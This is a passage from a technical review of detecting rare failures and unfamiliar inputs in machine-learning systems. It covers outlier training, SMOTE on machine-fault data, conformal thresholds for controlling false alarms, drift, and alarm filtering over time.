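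AP-OOD was also tested on sound recordings of machines, again after training without outliers. It learned from seven types of machine and detected 78% of recordings of eight other types at a 5% false-alarm rate. Flagging the recordings on which a classifier was unsure detected 64%. A faulty machine of a familiar type might be harder to detect than a machine of an unfamiliar type.

Engineers who train a detector without failures still need some to choose its settings. Hofmann and colleagues chose AP-OOD's settings by testing on web texts, even for the version that was not trained on them. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that changing the outliers used for tuning changed which detector performed best on a standard image benchmark.

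Their solution is to hide some of the classifier's categories, retrain the classifier on the others and treat images from the hidden categories as failures. They choose the settings that work best on average over many random splits. For CIFAR-10, this required 50 retrained networks.

Mondal and colleagues compared tuning on hidden categories with tuning on random noise or on images altered to fool the classifier. The benefit of hidden categories was clearest for detectors with several settings. On 12 test sets for two small-image classifiers, they gave the best ROC-AUC in ten cases each for a detector with three settings and one with seven. In one case, tuning the seven-setting detector on noise gave a ROC-AUC of 0.518, close to chance, while hidden categories gave 0.787. The results were less clear on the largest dataset, ImageNet-1K. According to the article's text, hidden categories gave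 the best results on all five test sets for the seven-setting detector with one of the two networks, but its table shows three.

They also compared hidden categories with real outliers chosen by the benchmark's designers. For the seven-setting detector, hidden categories did slightly better on three of four datasets when test images resembled ordinary ones, but real outliers did better on all four when test images were very different. This makes sense because the hidden categories come from the same collection as the others, so they give the detector practice mainly with subtle differences.

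An engineer who has too few real failures for training could still use them for tuning. The January 2026 comparison of industrial anomaly detectors found that labelled faults helped only above a minimum number, which supports using a smaller set for tuning instead. But with so few failures, the engineer may choose a poor detector by chance.

### Rare faults in machines

Two recent studies compare SMOTE with other treatments on machine faults. Lazanas and Kampouropoulos (2026), in *Breaking the Homogeneity Assumption*, used simulated readings from a milling-type production process, with 10,000 examples and a failure rate of 3.4%. They set aside 15% for testing before any oversampling. The published rates imply a test set with 51 failures and 1,449 sound examples, and the following results for a random forest:

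| Treatment | Failures found | False alarms | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class weighting | 30 | 0 | 0.835 |
| Random undersampling | 47 | 171 | 0.724 |
| SMOTE | 40 | 36 | 0.752 |
| One generator for all failures | 44 | 45 | 0.825 |
| One generator for each of four failure types | 45 | 34 | 0.857 |

SMOTE found ten more failures than class weighting but added 36 false alarms and worsened the ranking. Lowering the threshold of the class-weighted forest might have found as many failures as SMOTE with fewer false alarms, but Lazanas and Kampouropoulos did not try this.

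The specialised generators did better than SMOTE on both measures. Each is a GAN trained on failures with one physical cause, such as overheating or tool wear. This keeps the method from blending unrelated failures, which SMOTE can do. The failure-type labels add a little outside knowledge.

The specialised generators' advantage over SMOTE is still uncertain. With 51 test failures, the 95% interval for discovery is 65% to 88% for SMOTE and 77% to 95% for the specialised generators. Lazanas and Kampouropoulos also tuned each generator over 100 trials to maximise the random forest's PR-AUC on validation data, but ran SMOTE with its default settings. The gain in PR-AUC over class weighting was only 0.022.

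The effect of class weighting depended heavily on the learner. A support vector machine with the same kind of weights found 48 failures but raised 123 false alarms. With SMOTE instead, it found 44 failures and raised 120 false alarms. The forest raised no false alarms, which fits the earlier explanation that weights have little effect on trees whose final groups contain only one class.

*Improving Failure Prediction in Aircraft Fastener Assembly Using Synthetic Data* (Lahr, Savazzi and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset with far fewer failures. A robot screwed collars onto aircraft fasteners 479 times, and 61 of these attempts ended in a jam. Several kinds of neural network learned to recognise jams from force and torque readings, and in some cases also from the rotation angle. About 49 jams were available for training and 12 for testing.

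Lahr and colleagues compared the original data with class weighting and two amounts of SMOTE. The first brought all three outcomes (mounted, not mounted and jammed) to 243 examples each, and the second to 972 each. The table shows the average share of test jams that some of the networks found:

| Network | Original data | Class weighting | SMOTE, 243 per class | SMOTE, 972 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
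| Vision transformer, with angle | 0% | 1% | 92% | 25% |
| Transformer, with angle | 0% | 36% | 75% | 0% |
| Transformer, without angle | 0% | 34% | 42% | 75% |
| Convolutional network, without angle | 25% | 20% | 25% | 42% |
| Simple network, without angle | 0% | 81% | 0% | 0% |

Rebalancing was clearly useful, because without it nine of the ten combinations of network and input found no jams. The best form of rebalancing is much less clear. Averaged over all ten combinations, class weighting found 36% of the jams, the smaller amount of SMOTE 32% and the larger amount 23%. SMOTE did better on the study's other measure, the share of assemblies predicted to be mounted that really were. This averaged 84% with the smaller amount of SMOTE and 70% with class weighting.

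Lahr and colleagues recommend the vision transformer that found 11 of the 12 jams (92%, with a 95% interval of about 65% to 98%). The same network found only three when they added more synthetic data. Such large swings are unsurprising, because the automated search for each network's settings maximised precision on mounted fasteners and ignored jams. The study's significance tests compare repeated training runs, which doesn't account for the small number of test jams. The study also doesn't report how many sound assemblies the networks classified as jammed, so readers cannot calculate the false-alarm rate or tell how much of the improvement came from a changed threshold.

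### Transfer to unseen kinds of failure

Engineers would most like to know whether extra examples of known failures help a detector find new kinds. Wang's experiment is still the most direct test. It left out one type of equipment fault at a time, and the detector was worse at finding the missing types than a scan trained on no faults.

In a milder version of this experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the 20 of their 90 kinds of synthetic object that also appeared in the test photographs, then retrained. Average precision for their main detector fell only slightly, from 48.7% to 47.2% on RoadObstacle, from 26.0% to 25.8% on RoadAnomaly and from 32.0% to 30.5% on LostAndFound, so it had evidently learned something general about unusual objects.

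As a control, the researchers removed 20 kinds of object that did not appear in the tests. This lowered the main detector's scores by at most 0.5 percentage points. But for a second detector, which also takes text descriptions, average precision on LostAndFound fell from 29.2% to 25.1%. Removing the matching kinds had lowered it slightly less, to 25.6%. Losing variety may therefore matter as much as losing the right objects. The evidence is weak, because scores on LostAndFound varied by more than a percentage point between repeated runs of the main detector. The researchers also did not score the removed kinds separately, so good results on other objects could hide a large loss on the removed ones.

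The translation experiment by Hofmann and colleagues shows that outliers can also make a detector worse. They trained AP-OOD for an English-to-French translation model, with and without 100,000 texts from the web. The discovery rates at a 5% false-alarm rate were:

| Unfamiliar texts | No outliers | 100,000 outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Koran | 9% | 88% |
| Subtitles | 34% | 71% |
| News discussions, first set | 12% | 51% |
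| News discussions, second set | 11% | 50% |
| News test set from 2014 | 5% | 37% |
| Computing | 78% | 83% |
| Medical | 38% | 20% |
| Legal | 11% | 4% |

Average discovery doubled from 25% to 51%, but discovery of medical texts nearly halved and discovery of legal texts fell below the 5% expected from flagging at random. These losses were much larger than the variation between repeated runs. Hofmann and colleagues warn that the choice of outliers shapes the boundary the detector learns, which may then be wrong for other kinds of unfamiliar input.

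Luo and colleagues also tested transfer by running their ImageNet detector on altered images. When they changed the images' artistic style, the classifier's accuracy fell to 16%. The steep slope detector found 81% of the errors, up from 38% on ordinary images, but it also flagged 56% of the correct predictions. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it found only 11% of the errors, compared with 19.5% on ordinary images. On strongly blurred images, it found between 10% and 15% at the same rate. The detector kept some of its ability to rank predictions, but its threshold did not transfer, so a false-alarm rate measured on ordinary images would have been badly misleading.

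### Comparisons at equal false-alarm rates

Only Luo and colleagues and Hofmann and colleagues report how many failures their detectors find, before and after a change in training, at the same false-alarm rate. At 5% false alarms, the average discovery rates were:

| Study | Change in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Errors weighted 20 times | 7.0% | 6.1% |
| Luo and colleagues | Steep slope loss | 7.0% | 19.5% |
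| Hofmann and colleagues, summaries | 10,000 outliers | 95.3% | 99.9% |
| Hofmann and colleagues, translation | 100,000 outliers | 24.8% | 50.6% |

Li and colleagues and Mondal and colleagues report ROC-AUC, and Ilyas and colleagues report average precision. Neither metric gives the gain at a particular false-alarm rate. In the maintenance study, the specialised generators and SMOTE produced almost the same number of false alarms, 34 and 36, so their discovery rates can be roughly compared. The fastener study does not allow such a comparison. None of these experiments compares SMOTE with an untreated detector at the same false-alarm rate.

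## Keeping false alarms at a chosen rate in use

Engineers can choose the false-alarm rate after training, regardless of the mix of failures and normal inputs in the training data. This requires only in-distribution (ID) inputs, which are plentiful even when failures are scarce.

### A threshold from held-out inputs

The engineer sets aside some ID inputs before training, scores them with the trained detector and places the threshold at the quantile that gives the chosen false-alarm rate. With 400 held-out inputs and a target of 5%, the threshold goes between the 20th and 21st highest scores. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) describes this procedure for a detector trained with synthetic outliers.

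The held-out inputs must not be used for training or oversampling. Borderline-SMOTE and ADASYN, for example, select which failures to oversample based on their ID neighbours, so those neighbours influence the detector. A constant shift in the scores does not affect a threshold set this way (see the theory section).

A default threshold of 0.5 gives much less control over the false-alarm rate. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) built a monitor that flags frames in which a driverless car's object detector has missed a road user. Misses occurred in 13.5% of the training frames, but the training procedure sampled frames with and without misses equally often. Three training runs ranked the test frames almost equally well, with a mean ROC-AUC of 0.704 and a standard deviation of 0.003. But at a threshold of 0.5, the false-alarm rate averaged 37%, with a standard deviation of nine percentage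 points. Setting each run's threshold at a quantile of held-out scores would probably have removed most of that variation.

### The conformal version

Conformal p-values turn the quantile rule into a guarantee that holds for any detector. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give low scores to unusual inputs. With high scores for unusual inputs, as in the earlier sections, their formula becomes

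p(x) = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as x's) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of held-out ID inputs. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, the system flags x when p(x) ≤ α.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the held-out inputs and the new sound input would not change their joint distribution. If there are no ties, the new input is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. With 99 held-out inputs, it has a 1% chance of scoring above all of them, which is when p(x) reaches its minimum of 1/100. A 1% rate requires at least 99 held-out inputs, because with 98, p(x) could never fall to 1% and the detector would never raise an alarm.

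In *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, Thai and Nguyen (2026) tested a detector of factory defects that had only four or eight defect-free images of each product, fewer than the minimum. At targets of 1%, 5% and 10%, it raised no false alarms but also found no defects, because p could not fall below 20% with four images or 11% with eight.

Even with enough inputs, the guarantee holds only on average over the held-out sets an engineer might have drawn. An unlucky set gives a threshold that is too low for as long as the detector uses it. Bates and colleagues note that, for continuous scores, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. For a 1% target, this gives:

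| Held-out inputs | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1.5% | Chance that it exceeds 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 22% | 14% |
| 499 | 13% | 3% |
| 1,999 | 2% | under 0.1% |

An engineer who wants more certainty that the true false-alarm rate is no higher than the chosen rate can use a stricter rule. With 999 held-out inputs, the ordinary 1% rule flags an input if at most nine of them score at least as high. Lowering the limit from nine to five gives a better than 90% chance that the true rate is 1% or less, but the detector will find fewer failures.

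The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the detector finds failures. In the earlier example with two normal distributions, a false-alarm rate of 1% gives a discovery rate of 37%. A detector that assigned scores at random would satisfy the same guarantee and find 1% of failures. The guarantee also applies to only one detector at a time. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) uses three detectors, each with a 5% target, and in its strictest setting accepts an input only if all three do. If their false alarms were independent, the combined rate would be about 14%.

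Engineers who care more about precision can instead limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method for this, works with conformal p-values. The procedure sorts the p-values of a batch of m inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. This requires more held-out data. To flag 50 inputs out of 10,000 with at most 20% false alarms on average, all 50 need p-values of 0.001 or less, which requires at least 999 held-out inputs. This guarantee also holds only on average over possible held-out sets.

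### A threshold from costs

A fixed false-alarm rate ignores how much harm a missed failure does. If an input has a probability q of being a failure, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − q)c_FA, and accepting it has an expected cost of q·c_miss. Here c_FA is the cost of a false alarm and c_miss the cost of a miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

q > c_FA / (c_FA + c_miss)

If a miss is 50 times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

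This rule needs calibrated probabilities. The table applies different rules to 10,000 inputs from the two-normal example, of which 150 are failures. It counts each false alarm as one unit of cost and each miss as 50:

| Rule | Failures missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 150 | 0 | 7,500 |
| False-alarm rate of 1% | 94 | 99 | about 4,800 |
| 2% threshold, calibrated probabilities | 29 | about 1,260 | about 2,700 |
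| 2% threshold, probabilities from fully balanced training | 0 | about 8,180 | about 8,200 |

The cost rule does much better than the 1% rate when the probabilities are calibrated. With the inflated probabilities from balanced training, it flags 83% of the sound inputs, which makes it worse than having no detector. An engineer who oversamples must therefore correct or recalibrate the probabilities before using this rule.

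Weighing misses against false alarms can also show that a detector is too weak to be worth using. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold by how serious a miss is relative to a false alarm. They report false-alarm rates of 24% at 50% discovery, 50% at 80% and 76% at 95%. About 15% of their test frames contained a miss. If each undetected miss counted as 50 false alarms, running the monitor at 95% discovery would be equivalent to about 1,020 false alarms per 1,000 frames, compared with about 850 for flagging every frame.

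### When sound inputs drift

A threshold keeps its false-alarm rate only while new in-distribution (ID) inputs resemble the held-out ones used to set it. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured this effect in 96 settings that covered images, text and documents. With a target of 10%, a threshold set on training data gave a false-alarm rate of 19.4%, while one set on held-out ID inputs from the test data gave 10.0%.

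Balachandran attributes the excess to drift between the training and test data, mainly in how widely the features varied. Some of it may instead come from rescaling the features using the training inputs alone, since new inputs often vary more than the ones used to fit such a rescaling, even without drift. In either case, the quantile rule worked when the calibration inputs came from the right source.

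Image noise can have a similar effect. In Thai and Nguyen's experiment with four defect-free images per product and a 20% target, the false-alarm rate on one collection of products was 21% for clean images and 34% for noisy ones. The rates varied widely between products, with half falling between 17% and 48%. On a second collection, the rate stayed below 15% under every kind of distortion they tried, so it is hard to predict whether the rate will be above or below the target.

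More images of familiar products would not guarantee the false-alarm rate on a new one. Thai and Nguyen calculate how many products an engineer must test to be 95% confident that the average false-alarm rate on new products is below a limit, without assuming anything about how the rates vary. Even if no tested product produces a false alarm, the engineer needs at least 14 products for a 20% limit and 59 for a 5% limit. The same calculation gives 299 for a 1% limit. It would apply equally to hospitals, machines or cities, and the required number refers to how many of them are tested, not how many readings are taken.

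Balachandran also proposes resetting the threshold using recent unlabelled inputs. Suppose at most 5% of recent inputs are failures, and the target false-alarm rate is 10%. The system flags the highest-scoring 9.5% of inputs. Since at least 95% of the inputs are sound, the false-alarm rate cannot exceed 10%, even if every flagged input is sound. The full method estimates the limit on failures from the data and adds a margin for sampling error. In 1,695 tests with substantial drift, the false-alarm rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%. The median discovery rate was 67% of what a threshold set with labelled test data would have achieved.

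Some loss of this kind is unavoidable without labels. If high scores become more common, sound inputs may have drifted, or more failures may have arrived that resemble the most unusual sound inputs. Balachandran proves that unlabelled data cannot distinguish the two cases. In the worst case, a method that keeps the false-alarm rate at α under drift can find at most this share of failures:

α / (π + α(1 − π))

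where π is the base rate. For a 10% target and a 5% base rate, the limit is 69%. For a 1% target and a base rate of 1.5%, it is only 40%. Real failures are usually easier to tell apart from sound inputs than this worst case assumes.

Labels remove the ambiguity, and some systems produce them in normal use. In the aircraft study, every flagged design goes to the simulator, so the engineers could count false alarms as they occurred. Because failures are rare, dividing that count by the total number of designs gives almost exactly the false-alarm rate. This check would not reveal a fall in the discovery rate.

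Detectors that learn from their own unchecked alarms can get much worse. Balachandran tested a type that stores the inputs it considers most unusual and treats them as examples of failure. When failures were rare and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the stored examples were soon inputs that were not failures. ROC-AUC fell by an average of 0.163, and by 0.114 when Balachandran repeated the experiment with new random seeds. Oversampling such a store would mostly repeat mislabelled examples. Storing an input only after comparing it with a fixed set of known ID inputs prevented the decline, but did not make the detector better than one that never adapted.

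### One threshold for many kinds of sound input

An overall false-alarm rate can hide large differences between kinds of in-distribution input. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) examined three OOD detectors on image classifiers whose most common category had 100 times as many training images as the rarest. All three detectors tended to flag images from rare categories as OOD and to mistake OOD images for members of common categories.

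This imbalance differs from the shortage of failures because the rare examples here are sound. The classifier was trained on few of them, so its predictions for them are less confident, and the detector treats low confidence as a sign that an input is OOD. Liu and colleagues' method, ImOOD, adds a correction during training that raises the estimated probability of being ID for inputs that resemble a rare category. On a small-image dataset, it raised the share of OOD images found at a 5% false-alarm rate from 67% to 70%. On a larger dataset, adding it to an existing method raised discovery from 12% to 26%. These are overall figures, so they do not show how far the false-alarm rate on rare categories fell.

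Researchers were still working on the problem in late 2025. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) treats common and rare categories separately in training and sorts the training outliers by whether they resemble common or rare categories. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also trains with outliers and aims to classify rare categories about as accurately as common ones.

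When false-alarm rates differ between kinds of input, the overall rate also changes with the mix of inputs. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 4% of a common kind of input and 14% of a rare kind. If the rare kind makes up 10% of sound inputs, the overall rate is 5%. If its share grows to 40%, the overall rate rises to 8%, even though the rate for each kind is unchanged. Guarrera, Jin and colleagues simulated such changes in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) and found that the overall rate moved further from its 5% target as the mix of categories changed more.

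Their remedy is to set a separate threshold for each category the classifier predicts. This kept each category's false alarm rate close to 5%, but it needs enough held-out inputs in every category. A conformal 1% rate would require 99 per category, which the rarest categories may not have. The method also relies on the classifier's prediction, so a rare input that the classifier assigns to a common category is still compared with the wrong threshold.

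Sometimes the relevant groups have no labels. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, studied models that predict how surrounding traffic will move. The prediction errors fell into a low group and a high group, and the high group made up 6% to 42% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. A threshold suited to a quiet motorway would raise too many alarms in a busy city centre, so their detector estimates the current group from the size of the error and adjusts its threshold.

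### Filtering alarms over time

When inputs arrive in sequence, a system can wait for more evidence before it raises an alarm. *LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used two thresholds to detect situations such as an approaching ambulance or a stopped school bus in simulated driving. An alarm starts when the risk score passes the higher threshold and ends only when the score falls below the lower one. In 30 minutes of ordinary driving, this filter cut the share of frames wrongly flagged from 8.29% to 0.98%, or from about 1,490 frames to 176 at ten frames a second.

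The extent to which the filter causes missed or delayed detections is unknown. Cheng and colleagues report that their system detected 99.8% of dangerous events, on average 2.5 seconds before the annotated start, but they do not give these figures both with and without the filter. Nor do they compare the filter with a single, stricter threshold, which would also lower the false-alarm rate.

Yatbaz and colleagues compared a monitor that uses one frame with a version that uses four. At a threshold of 0.5, using four frames lowered the false-alarm rate from 47.3% to 37.0%, but it also lowered the discovery rate from 73.5% to 66.1%. When both versions were set to 80% discovery, the false-alarm rate was 53.5% with one frame and 50.2% with four. The extra frames improved the monitor, but much of the apparent reduction in false alarms at the 0.5 threshold came from a change in the effective threshold.

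A more formal method, CUSUM, adds up evidence from successive prediction errors. Guo and Su describe the standard version, in which the running total after error e_t is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log(g(e_t)/f(e_t)))

Let f be the density of errors in normal conditions and g their density after a change. The system raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit b. In the standard theory, which assumes independent errors and known densities, the average time between false alarms grows at least exponentially with b, while the detection delay grows roughly in proportion to b. Raising b by 2.3 therefore multiplies the guaranteed average time between false alarms by ten and adds a roughly fixed number of steps to the delay. The method suits lasting changes, since a brief failure may end before the total reaches the limit.

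Engineers have to estimate these quantities in practice. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) notes the same trade-off in driving between false alarms and detection delay. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) measures it for models that process radio signals. A threshold calculated from the variance of the scores met its false-alarm target in 113 of 135 configurations, but in the worst case the average time to a false alarm was only a fifth of the target. A safer calibration that allowed for extreme scores lengthened the detection delay by a median factor of 1.22 and helped least where the original threshold already met its target.
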